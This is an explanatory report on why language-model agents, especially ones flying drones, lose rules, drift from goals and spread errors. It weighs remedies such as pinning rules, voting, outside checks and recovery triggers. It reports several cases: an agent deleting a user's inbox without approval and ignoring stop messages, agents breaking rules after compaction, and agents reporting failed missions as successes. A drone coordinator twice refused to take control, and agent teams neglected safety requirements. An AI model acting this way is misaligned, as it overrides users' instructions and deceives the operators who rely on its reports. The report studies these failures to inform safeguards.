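Compaction can't explain the ignored stop messages either, since they were new. The model may have processed them and continued, or the software may not have passed them to the model in time. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that other users told Yue a plain "stop" is a fixed command in OpenClaw, but her messages all contained other words.

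### Rules that a summary leaves out

Researchers have since tested whether compaction can produce this behaviour. The experiments described here used office, programming and finance tasks, and none involved a drone or a military order. The violation rates may therefore not carry over to vehicles, but a drone's harness that compacts text in the same way could also lose rules.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, rebuilt the inbox task with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction at 100,000 tokens. After a scripted message told it to continue, it deleted email without approval in 30 sessions. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the approval instruction (37%), and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8%). In one session, the summary had also turned a request for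 suggestions into a task of deleting promotional email. These results make Yue's explanation plausible, but they can't confirm what happened in her inbox.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) reports a broader test of seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each model was given a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, then some routine work, then a request that would break the rule. No model broke a rule while the rule was in view. After one compaction, the models broke 30% of the rules on average, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

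Whether the rule was broken depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rule 7% of the time after reading its own summary and 53% of the time after reading one by DeepSeek, a difference that a safety test of the acting model alone would have missed.

Chen also found that compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to one organisation, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for norms that models often follow anyway, such as not disclosing private data. Entries on a no-strike list probably resemble the spending limit. A model may refuse to attack a hospital because of its training, but its training data can't include the fact that a particular warehouse now shelters refugees.

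In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of shortening the text separately from the effect of losing the rule. They gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, simulated office and computing jobs in which a forbidden action became available partway through, though the models could always finish by a permitted route. In four of these jobs, the models committed no violations when summaries kept the limits, but committed violations in 87% of runs when summaries were written to omit them.

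| Experiment | Rule in full view | Compacted | Compacted, rule kept or restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues, one model | 0% | 30% | 13% |
| Chen, seven models | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Ying and colleagues, five models | 0% | 87%, limits deliberately omitted | 0% |

The 87% shows what can happen once a rule is gone, but it doesn't measure how often summaries lose one. In a separate set of six jobs, Ying and colleagues' models took the forbidden action in 9% of the runs where it was available, even though the limits were still fully visible.

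### Ten compactions

The simple formula for chains of steps also works for compactions. If a restriction survives each one with probability $r = 0.98$, its chance of surviving ten is

$$0.98^{10} \approx 0.82$$

Nearly one mission in five would finish without the restriction. If each of those missions gave the model a chance to break it, and the model did so 37% of the time, as in the inbox sessions, about 7% of all missions would end in a violation because of the lost restriction. To keep a restriction through ten compactions 99% of the time, each compaction would have to keep it 99.9% of the time.

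A list is less likely to survive intact if its entries can disappear separately. If each of ten entries independently had a 98% chance of surviving each compaction, all ten would survive ten compactions only 13% of the time. If the summary always kept or dropped the list as a whole, with the same 98% chance each time, the figure would be 82%.

Most measured survival rates are well below 98%. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, 0.92 rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth. The summary instruction had explicitly asked for constraints that should persist.

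A constant loss rate does not fit these figures. A rule had about a 69% chance of surviving the first compaction. At that rate, fewer than 3% of the rules would have survived ten compactions, but about 36% did. One reason is probably that models differ so much. On average, Claude Opus 4.6's summaries left out 0.51 of the three rules, GPT-5.4's left out 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex's left out 2.73. A single value of $r$ for all language models would therefore be misleading.

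The losses hardly showed in task scores. Triggering compaction as early as 160,000 tokens made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. A mission success rate could also hide a missing restriction, as it hid the hovers of the wrong length. Salle and colleagues could not show that the losses caused rule-breaking, because the agents that cheated began cheating before the first compaction.

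In 44 real programming sessions, compaction kept 81% of users' constraints. It lost 6% of the instructions about what to build but 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can reread its own files to work out what it is building, but those files may not mention what it must not touch. Similarly, a drone can find the launcher again with its camera, but the image won't show that the ground around the clinic is off limits.

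In contrast, the summaries in Wang, Zhang and colleagues' main tests kept only 17% of rules on average. These tests were harder because most placed one stray instruction at the start of about 100,000 tokens of mostly unrelated text. Even so, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of rules in one kind of session and under 7% in another. Summaries may keep more rules from mission logs than from stitched-together chats, but an engineer would have to measure this on actual logs.

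### Rules that are still in the text

A model can also stop following a restriction that nobody has removed. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested 12 models in simulated computer-repair sessions of up to 25 turns. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but always included a required incident number. Two other models showed a similar pattern, while Gemma 4 31B followed nearly every rule throughout.

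A supervisor could think an agent is obedient because it still reports in the required format, even after it has stopped following its prohibitions. But Gamage tested only formatting rules and did not test whether models abandon serious prohibitions at the same rate.

The amount of text predicted failures better than the number of turns did. Gamage added 20 long descriptions of cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in all. In the two models also given neutral padding for comparison, the subject matter of the descriptions accounted for at least 62% of the added failures. DroneServer's tool descriptions are more than twice as long in total, so they might cause some failures of this kind even on a short drone mission.

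Newer text can also pull a model away from its whole objective, a problem researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated investment fund. They told each model to either maximise profit or minimise emissions, then sent it news and emails that favoured the opposite aim. All four models drifted to some degree. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software did best, staying almost entirely on its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. A prompt that stated the goal more forcefully reduced drift in every model.

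Newer models resist this pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the test with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B, and found essentially no drift over 30 steps. It then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the assigned goal. The takeover test used a single GPT-4o-mini run, so another history might give different results. Still, the result suggests a risk for vehicles that fly using a small onboard model while the link is down and then pass the history to a larger one.

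In another version, the models had to pursue low emissions first and switch to profit later. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini, most invested new money in profitable shares but failed to sell the shares already held. If a commander adds a restriction during a mission, a drone agent might similarly apply it to new commands but leave running an earlier command that violates it.

### Repeating, pinning and checking

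The simplest remedy is to repeat the rule. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues restated the instruction straight after compaction, the number of sessions with unapproved deletions fell from 30 to 13. Some of the remaining failures may come from the wording, because a model could read "continue" as the permission required by "until I tell you to". The rule also has to be repeated often enough. Gamage estimates that Mistral Large 3's compliance with the bullet-point ban fell to 50% at about turn 11, but the margin of error runs from turn 5 to turn 17, so a reminder every ten turns might come too late.

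Another option is to compact sooner. In sessions with many tool calls, summaries of 10,000-token histories kept up to about 90% of rules, far more than summaries of long histories. But compacting sooner also means compacting more often, and a rule with a 90% chance of surviving each compaction has only a 35% chance of surviving ten.

Pinning stores a rule outside the summary and restores its exact wording after every compaction. It eliminated violations in all seven models Chen tested and added only about 47 tokens. In a test of three models, it did not increase refusals of permitted actions. Tom's Hardware suggests something similar for OpenClaw, whose memory file survives compaction. The harness still has to reload such a file, because Chen found that rules entered into the conversation as memory entries were almost as vulnerable as ordinary instructions.

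The system also needs a way to choose what to pin. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to copy rules from the user's messages into a separate list. The list preserved over 90% of the rules, and models given it chose the compliant answer 93% to 96% of the time. Because Qwen read only the user's messages, it would miss a restriction the agent found in a mission document.

Pinning is less reliable when someone appears to cancel the rule. Chen's models broke the pinned rules 17% of the time after receiving a message written as though the operator were replacing them. Labelling the rules as impossible to override in conversation reduced this rate only to 10%. A real commander sometimes needs to lift a restriction, so the harness needs a way to authenticate the change outside the text the model reads.

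Long lists are also awkward to pin. A no-strike list of 5,000 entries at 20 tokens each would take 100,000 tokens, and the model would still have to find the relevant entry. Software can instead compare the coordinates of each proposed strike with a stored list and block any match, as DroneServer does with its geofence. This works even if the model has completely lost track of the restriction. It fails if the list is out of date, the coordinates are wrong or the protected object moves, as an ambulance does.

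Rules that need judgement are the hardest to check this way. *Ghost in the Context* (2026) describes a monitor that blocks violations of rules engineers can write in a formal language. Before the monitor can act, the model may have to decide which customer a policy covers or whether a condition has been met. A rule of engagement such as "fire only at vehicles that show hostile intent" requires a similar decision. A program could require a field marked "hostile intent confirmed" before it releases a weapon, but if the model fills in that field, the program checks only that the model gave the required answer.

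## Whether checking and replanning stop errors from accumulating

A model that fills in a field marked "hostile intent confirmed" is checking its own work. Other checks use information the model did not produce, and they can catch mistakes that the model would miss however carefully it checked.

In self-review, the model rereads its plan or log for mistakes. An outside check compares the log with separate evidence, such as telemetry. Replanning changes the plan after either kind of check finds a problem. Self-review would miss the false "corner one reached" entry from the square survey, because the log is consistent with itself, but comparing the log with the drone's position would expose the error. If the model then replans without removing the entry, the new plan may start from the same mistake.

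### Why a second look can add little

Suppose a planner picks the wrong truck 2% of the time and a checker misses 10% of the wrong picks. If the two go wrong for unrelated reasons, the wrong truck gets through 0.2% of the time. But a blurred image or an ambiguous order can mislead both. If a share $s$ of the planner's errors has such a common cause and the checker misses all of those, then with a planner error rate $e$ and a miss rate $m$ for the remaining errors, the error rate after the check is

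$$e\,[\,s + (1-s)\,m\,]$$

With $s$ at one half, the wrong truck gets past the checker 1.1% of the time. More checkers of the same kind reduce $m$, but they cannot bring this rate below $es$, which here is 1%. A photograph from another angle could lower the rate more than any number of extra checkers, because it reduces $s$.

Self-review is close to the worst case for catching errors, since the same model reads the same text. Kraishan's *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (October 2026) tested how well agents notice faults in their tools. It used six models (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, each with and without reasoning) on 24 multi-step tasks that ranged from travel booking to vehicle control. In each faulty run, one tool call returned either an explicit error or a plausible but wrong result, such as a number changed by 20% to 60%.

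The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of runs with a wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of runs where Kraishan had changed nothing. If false alarms were equally common in the faulty runs, the agents actually noticed about 88% of the explicit errors and 44% of the wrong values.

Kraishan also gave the two Claude versions an added instruction to check each result, but it made no measurable difference. The reasoning models noticed faults less often than their non-reasoning counterparts and changed their plans more often, but recovered no more often. All six models are well behind the best of late 2026, which may notice more faults.

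### Rejected commands and silent failures in the drone trials

A drone's command server can report some mistakes as explicit errors. In Ramos Silva and Burke's 2026 simulations, ordinary missions with at least one rejected or failed tool call still succeeded in 46 of 67 cases (69%) on ArduPilot and 39 of 74 (53%) on PX4. The PX4 failures were concentrated in missions where the model had to upload a complete plan to the autopilot. Results also depended heavily on the model. On ArduPilot, four models recovered in every such mission, while neither version of Grok 4.20 recovered in any.

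These figures are good evidence that a loop can correct its own errors. But a rejected command is easy to recover from, because DroneServer's refusals include a fix and the drone has not yet moved. In a flight on 15 August 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered from an unplanned geofence rejection in one turn.

The models handled silent errors much worse. The largest group of failures in the trials was 20 missions in which the model ordered a movement, received "success", and sent the next command without checking that the drone had arrived, even though the tool's description included an instruction to check. The models reported all 20 missions to the operator as successes. They made no false claims of success in 18 other failures where the error was visible.

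Models did not always recognise a failure when they had evidence of it. In one failed mission, the model reported the mission complete in the same message that gave a position 1,209 metres from the launch point. Outside information can also be wrong. In 30 of the 62 failures that models reported as successes, the model repeated a false success message from DroneServer.

### Unused evidence in 95 failed runs

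Agents in other kinds of work also overlook contradictory evidence. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November 2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 95 failed runs in which several agents shared a web research or programming task. For each run, the language model Claude read the whole log, found the earliest fault that led to the failure, and recorded whether anything in the log contradicted it.

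In the 88 runs where the fault's position could be compared, the median fault entered 18% of the way through. In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained contradictory evidence before the failure. No agent acted on that evidence in 88% of those 68 runs. Usually no agent mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to verify some gyms noted that the distances to them were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified.

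An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of these runs, but no response fully removed the error. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false assumption, so the agents got stuck again in a slightly different way. Similarly, a drone searching the wrong street could switch to a new search pattern but stay on that street.

These numbers come only from failed runs, so the 88% doesn't measure how often checking fails. If agents notice the evidence and fix the error, the run will probably succeed and be left out of the sample. The method also traced only faults whose effects lasted until the failure, which nearly guarantees that the agents hadn't fully fixed them. The agents did fix some other errors. In 11 runs, people who had previously labelled the logs blamed an earlier step than Claude did, and in most of these the agents had fixed that mistake and then failed because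 of another.

The labels are also uncertain. Wang and colleagues have no measure of how well Claude's annotations agree with a person's on the same questions, although the step Claude chose as the error's origin was within one step of the human-labelled decisive step in 59% of the 88 runs. In 16 runs of one system, a content filter crashed the agent and the harness issued an answer that no agent had written, so a late correction was impossible.

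The study is more useful as a guide to which remedies to try. Claude judged that returning the agents to their state just before the fault would have been enough to fix 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agents would have repeated it. An independent judge that read the unused evidence could have detected the fault in 74% of runs. Nobody has rerun the agents with such a judge, so that figure is an upper limit on what it might fix.

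Wang and colleagues also describe an office agent, from a different collection, that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where a file was. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. A rule that counted turns without progress could have stopped it even if the mistake went undetected.

### A recovery module for stuck drones

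The recovery system that Park and colleagues tested in June 2026 uses a rule of this kind to decide when a drone's local software should call the remote language model. The software calculates a score from 18 measurements, including progress towards the goal, time without progress and nearby obstacles. It calls the model if the score passes a threshold, or if the drone has stopped making progress and its path is blocked. It does not call the model if the drone is already near its goal, has used up its allowance of calls or made its last call too recently.

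The model chooses from a fixed list of recovery moves, such as resuming the route, repairing it locally, holding position or aborting, and cannot send flight commands. Local software checks the format of the answer, verifies the choice and passes it through a safety filter. If the answer fails a check or arrives too late, the local software continues on its own or holds position. Calls to the model took 4.7 seconds on average.

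Park and colleagues tested five ways of deciding when to call the model, in a total of 400 simulated runs. Half the runs used four hard layouts with obstacles and dead ends. To succeed, the drone had to finish within a metre of its goal in six minutes, without a collision, an altitude violation or a failure of the remote service. The table includes two extra tests that used only one part of the trigger.

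| When the software called the model | Successes in 40 hard runs |
|---|---|
| Never | 2 (5%) |
| No progress and path blocked | 16 (40%) |
| Learned score alone | 25 (63%) |
| At regular intervals | 25 (63%) |
| Once per mission | 30 (75%) |
| Learned score, or no progress and path blocked | 38 (95%) |
| Detailed hand-written rules | 39 (98%) |

Of the two remaining failures with the full trigger, one came from a score just below the threshold and the other from a remote call that timed out. On a small real drone in one blocked layout, successful flights rose from zero out of ten to all ten.

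This is strong evidence that a well-timed call can free a stuck drone, but the rise from 5% to 95% probably overstates what a language model adds to a good navigation system. In a separate check, the same local software had completed all 30 attempts at one of the four hard layouts, but in the main test it completed at most 2 of 10 there. Better conventional software might have achieved part of the improvement without a language model.

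The trigger also detects only a lack of progress. A drone flying smoothly towards the wrong building is making progress by every measurement the software takes, so it would never set off the trigger.

### Safeguards written after repeated failures

Engineers can also add checks for mistakes they have already seen. Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* for Web-of-Drones, a system in which one language model directs a simulated swarm. After repeated failures in early trials, they wrote safeguards for three situations: the model treats a task as complete without checking the drones' state, it keeps making tool calls that achieve nothing, or it tries to stop while a drone is still flying or has its motors armed. In each case, the harness inserts a short message telling the model to check the drones' state again and complete the missing steps.

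The outside evidence therefore triggers the check, but the model still has to make the correction. In tests published in May 2026, with ten drones and ten runs per mission, models often failed to do so. Grok 4.1 Fast reached the objective of an area-coverage mission in all ten runs but ended three of them without landing and disarming every drone. GPT-5.2 reached the planned positions in several runs but completed only two, mostly because it also failed to land and disarm every drone. GLM 4.7 completed all ten. A harness that landed the remaining drones itself would not depend on the model following the message.

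The safeguards also missed wrong decisions based on good information. In another mission, the drones collected readings from sensors in a field, and the model had to turn on irrigation if the average humidity was at most 57% or the temperature at least 30°C. GPT-5.2 collected every reading in nine of ten runs but made the right decision in only four, although a single line of code could have applied the rule correctly every time.

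Iannoli and colleagues conclude that such safeguards make missions more reliable, which is plausible. But their controlled comparison removed a planning tool, not the safeguards, so it does not show how many errors the safeguards prevented.

### A million steps without an error

Another way to check a decision is to ask for it several times and take a vote. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used this method in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025) on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. An agent that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would almost certainly fail.

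Their system, MAKER, gave each move to fresh calls of GPT-4.1 mini. Each call received only the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, so the model had no record of old mistakes to continue from. The system discarded overlong or badly formatted answers and collected votes until one answer led by three. If the right answer has probability $p$ and a single wrong answer takes the rest, the right one wins by a lead of $k$ votes with probability

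$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

At $p = 0.999$ and $k = 3$, the vote picks a wrong answer about once in a billion decisions. MAKER solved the whole puzzle without an error, which shows that long chains of model decisions can succeed.

The formula also shows that voting lowers accuracy on steps where the model usually makes the same mistake. If the model is right only 40% of the time on a step, requiring a lead of three votes selects the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten selects it only 2% of the time.

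Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found steps like this in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of pieces swap places. Most steps were easy, but o4-mini got a few wrong more than half the time. It tended to drop a piece when it copied a long row of identical ones, while GPT-5.2 tended to add one. With 12 pieces on each side, voting on isolated steps solved the puzzle in 16% of attempts.

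One remedy, LEAD, first has the model generate the next move several times and accepts a unanimous answer. If the answers differ, the model works out the next eight moves from both the current position and the one before it. The system discards any forecast that contradicts moves already made, then chooses the next move by vote. With 12 pieces a side, success rose to 56%. With 13, where voting on isolated steps failed, LEAD succeeded 76% of the time.

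Looking ahead helps because a wrong move can lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which the model may then correct. But LEAD used about 7 million tokens per attempt at 13 pieces a side, or about 36,000 per move, and generating that many would be slow for a moving vehicle. LEAD also accepts a mistake if the first answers all agree on it. Pushkin and Abbé found that different models have trouble with largely different steps, so a vote among several models might avoid some of these mistakes, but they did not test this.

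A mission in the field rarely meets the conditions for MAKER's success. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the winning strategy and divided the task into steps in advance. They also gave the model the exact position of every disk, while a drone has only estimates of its own position and its target's. MAKER counted answers as the same only if they matched exactly, so two good routes that differ by a metre would split the vote. Most importantly, the errors have to be largely independent, but a hundred calls given the same blurred photograph of a truck may well all pick the same wrong truck.

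Voting could still suit a narrow choice from a fixed list, such as the recovery moves in Park and colleagues' system, when there is time to query the model more than once and its most common answer is usually right.

### When another attempt helps

Whether a loop should try again also depends on whether errors arise by chance or from a lasting cause. Suppose the first recovery attempt solves half of all problems. If every attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, three attempts will solve 87.5% of problems on average. But if half of the problems are always solved on the first attempt and the other half never are, three attempts will still solve only 50%. Both systems have the same success rate on the first attempt, so a tester has to repeat attempts on the same problem to tell them apart.

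A lost radio message is a chance error, and sending the command again will probably work. A command outside the geofence has a lasting cause, but the server identifies it, so a capable model can choose a different target. In both cases, the loop can correct itself because something outside the model reveals the fault in time to act. The correction also has to replace the faulty assumption, not just the next action. In the earlier review formula, the share of errors that a review repairs depends on both revealing the fault in time and replacing the assumption.

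Suppose an operator orders a survey of "the north field" and the model selects the wrong one. Telemetry confirms that the drone reached every corner of that field. No recovery rule triggers because the drone makes steady progress, and several calls to the model agree on the field because each call includes the same order. If strong wind interrupts the flight, the model may replan the route well but still send the drone back to the wrong field. The operator could catch the mistake by checking the chosen field on a map, preferably before takeoff.

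## How errors spread between agents that coordinate several vehicles

On a mission with several vehicles, a mistake can also pass from one model to another. If each drone has its own language-model agent, the agents share information as text. A false statement from one agent then enters the others' context windows and looks like any other fact. The other agents may act on it or repeat it, and the operator may take the repetition for confirmation.

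### Three drones and one misread report

Suppose three drones are looking for a red truck that has a 10% chance of being at a certain crossroads. A drone that looks there reports the truck 90% of the time if it is present and 10% of the time if it is not. Each independent report of the truck multiplies the odds that it is there by 9, the ratio of those two rates. The odds start at 1 to 9, so one report makes them even, or 50%. If all three drones look separately and report the truck, the odds rise to 81 to 1, or about 99%.

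Now suppose only the first drone looked, and it mistook a red van for the truck. The other two read its message and passed it on. The operator again has three reports, but they justify only 50% confidence, because the second and third drones would have sent the same message whether or not the truck was there.

Real teams will often fall somewhere between independent observation and pure repetition. If the second and third drones each have a 50% chance of repeating the first report and otherwise look for themselves, three matching reports justify about 75% confidence.

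Conventional software can make the same mistake. If a tracking filter treats three copies of one position measurement as three separate measurements, it calculates a standard error of 5.8 metres instead of 10 metres.

One remedy is to attach an identifier to every observation, so that software can count repeated reports only once. The identifier must stay attached when an agent rewords the report. Otherwise, if an agent turns "Red reports a truck at the crossroads" into "truck confirmed at the crossroads", the next reader can't tell how many drones saw the truck. Another remedy is for each drone to record what it sees before it reads its teammates' messages.

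### How far a false claim travels

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of spread in six software frameworks for teams of language-model agents. They gave the first agent a plausible but outdated notice about a data source and counted how many agents relied on it. Every agent did in five of the six frameworks, even in some teams with a reviewer.

Their model of the spread treats each teammate who holds the false claim as a separate chance to pass it on. If each chance succeeds with probability $\beta$, an agent that hears the claim from $m$ teammates adopts it with probability

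$$1-(1-\beta)^m$$

For groups in which every agent could talk to every other, the best fit was $\beta = 0.37$. At that value, an agent would adopt the claim 37% of the time after hearing it from one teammate and 75% of the time after hearing it from three, even though the repetition added no evidence. Agents rarely recovered, dropping the claim in at most 2.5% of rounds in the fitted model.

These were text tasks, and the notice was in the first agent's standing instructions, which models learn to trust. A drone whose own camera shows an empty road is more likely to reject a false sighting.

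Xie and colleagues also tested software that splits messages into single claims, records where each came from and blocks any that contradict confirmed claims. The software kept the false claim out of the final result in at least 89% of runs.

### A coordinator, a hierarchy or a group of equals

The structure of a team affects where an error can do the most damage. When every vehicle reports to a central coordinator and takes orders from it, the coordinator can contain one vehicle's mistakes but spreads its own to the whole team. In the two frameworks of this kind that Xie and colleagues tested, an error that began with the coordinator reached every agent, while one that began with a worker reached only 10% to 16% of them.

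A hierarchy adds leaders between the coordinator and the vehicles. (Fury has two layers, a planning model and the models on its vehicles below it.) A mistake by a middle leader may stay within one group, but a mistake at the top still reaches every group, and each layer that rewords an order may lose part of it. Information passed up the hierarchy has a similar problem. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which later agents in a sequence settled on a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

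In a group of equals, no single agent can stop the mission by failing, and any agent can challenge any other. But a false claim can also reach every agent directly, and in Xie and colleagues' tests it spread through such groups within three message steps. Challenges can also do harm, as in another case from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer*, where criticism from peers suppressed a correct minority view.

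The largest controlled comparison is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), from Google and MIT. It tested 260 combinations of model, task type and team structure. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tasks were web research, finance, office work, programming, computer administration and planning in the game Minecraft.

| Structure | Mean success | Mean reasoning turns | Error amplification in run records |
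|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents, results merged without checking | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Group of equals | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Central coordinator | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Coordinator, with some direct contact between workers | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The last column estimates how much extra work coordination failures created, not how often agents failed. Independent agents have a value of 17.2 in that column, but they failed only about 1.2 times as often as one agent (63% of tasks, compared with 53%). Error amplification also did not significantly predict success by itself once Kim, Gu and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams. The study is therefore good evidence against merging unchecked results, but weak evidence that a coordinator is better than a group of equals.

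The type of task mattered much more. In finance, where agents could research separate questions in parallel, a coordinator raised mean success from 35% to 63%. In Minecraft planning, where each action depends on the one before, it lowered success from 57% to 28%. By analogy, a team should be better at searching three separate fields than at a task in which one drone must find a target before another can approach it. The comparison put teams at some disadvantage because their members had to share one agent's computing budget, a limit that would not apply to drones with their own computers.

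### COLA's four flights

Few teams of language-model agents have flown real aircraft. *Collaborative LLM-Based Agents for Autonomous Multi-UAV Mission Execution* (Ludwig, Tuohy and Finnigan, 2026) describes one that did, a prototype called COLA that the company Stottler Henke built with US Air Force funding. COLA has a central coordinator, the Mission Supervisor, and one agent for each of three drones, named Red, Yellow and Blue. The coordinator and the agents all used GPT-4o, a model from May 2024.

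The supervisor reads a mission plan, divides its waypoints among the drones and reassigns waypoints when something changes. If the operator types "yellow come home, reassign 25-28 to blue", the model makes one call that brings Yellow back and another that gives waypoints 25-28 to Blue. The drone agents check that they can carry out a command before accepting it. They also monitor their batteries and fly home when necessary.

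The team first ran simulations in which the agents divided up a search and adapted to the early loss of a drone. It then made four live flights, which an outside group evaluated. A safety pilot launched each drone and handed over control in the air. One operator supervised all three drones through a chat window and a map, and could open the exact text behind any decision.

On the first flight, the supervisor divided the plan and the drones flew their routes. But wind made one drone miss the final waypoint that would have triggered its return home, so someone had to override it manually. On the second flight, the supervisor refused to take control because it judged the safety conditions unmet. The developers suspected a discrepancy in the reported altitude and changed the code, but the supervisor refused again on the third flight. They then revised the safety wording in the prompt, and the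 fourth flight worked. During that flight, the operator made an unplanned request to bring one drone home early and give its waypoints to another, and the agents did so.

Ludwig and colleagues count the first and fourth flights as successes, with one exception on the first. But their criteria rule out pilot intervention on the way home, so only the fourth succeeded completely. The two refusals show the weakness of a central coordinator, because one agent's judgement kept three drones from starting their mission. This failure was safe because the pilots still had control. If a wrong altitude had led the supervisor to accept control when it shouldn't have, that mistake would also have affected all three drones.

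The operator repeated the command after the refusal, but repeating it could not fix a cause that persisted. It is unclear whether the new prompt helped the supervisor interpret the altitude correctly or just made it less cautious. Four flights are too few to estimate a failure rate, and Ludwig and colleagues did not measure how often an error passed from one agent to another.

### Simulated missions with up to 30 drones

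*MultiUAV-Plat* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger test in simulation, with 1,500 tasks for fleets of 3 to 30 drones. The model received an order in ordinary language and could detect targets and obstacles only when a drone was near them. Hidden checks then tested whether the drones had carried out the order.

The table shows the share of tasks DeepSeek-v4-pro passed, first in a plain loop of reasoning and acting, then in Agent4Drone, a harness that adds shared memory and separate planning and verification stages.

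| Type of task | Tasks | Plain loop | Agent4Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic operations | 146 | 87.0% | 97.9% |
| Delivery | 73 | 86.3% | 97.3% |
| Communication | 32 | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| Navigation | 339 | 62.0% | 74.6% |
| Search | 396 | 69.7% | 70.2% |
| Multi-drone coordination | 514 | 48.1% | 54.1% |

Coordination was the hardest task type in both harnesses. Fleet size may not be the reason, because sessions with more drones generally also had more targets, denser obstacles and larger areas. A coordination task also has more ways to fail, since one drone out of place can spoil a formation of five.

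Agent4Drone's failures tended to occur in the same tasks, perhaps because one wrong assumption affected several drones. It passed 82.8% of the individual checks. If checks failed independently, a typical task with four checks would pass 47% of the time, but the overall pass rate was 70.3%.

Zhang and colleagues used one agent framework to direct all the drones, so their results show how well one system can direct a fleet, but not how errors pass between drones with separate agents.

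### When no agent is responsible for the whole mission

Evidence about separate agents comes mostly from office and software work. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined 1,642 runs and sorted the failures into a list of 14 types, called MAST, under three headings: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor verification. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives a breakdown by MAST type in which misalignment between agents accounts for 32.3%. Agents ignored a teammate's input in 1.9% of cases, went ahead without asking for clarification in 6.8%, and approved wrong output in 9.1%. If drone teams are similar, their agents will fail more often by not questioning what they receive than by ignoring it.

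Agents that coordinate vehicles may not fail in the same ways as the teams Cemri and colleagues studied. Those teams worked on software and mathematics tasks and used models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that they also shared a workspace, and it adds failures that arise when agents hold private information. In one of these, agents don't discover what their teammates can do. For example, a drone might keep circling a blurred shape because its agent doesn't know that another drone has a thermal camera.

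Teams can also be less careful than their members would be alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low. No program could do both, so the results showed which goal the agents had favoured. Either one agent wrote the whole program, or a manager divided the work among eight agents.

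With Claude Mythos Preview, the sepsis detection rate of the team's programs was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but 1 to 5 points for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1. On another task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. Tests of a single agent, or of a team on one task, are therefore a poor guide to how a team will behave on another task.

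Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent does its own part and none takes charge of the result. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program and less likely to fix any harm they found. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but the link was much weaker on the recommender task.

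Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The best remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements for the whole system and make one agent responsible for meeting them, with authority to change any agent's work. This brought teams back to about the level of a single agent on the sepsis task, and did the same for most models on the recommender.

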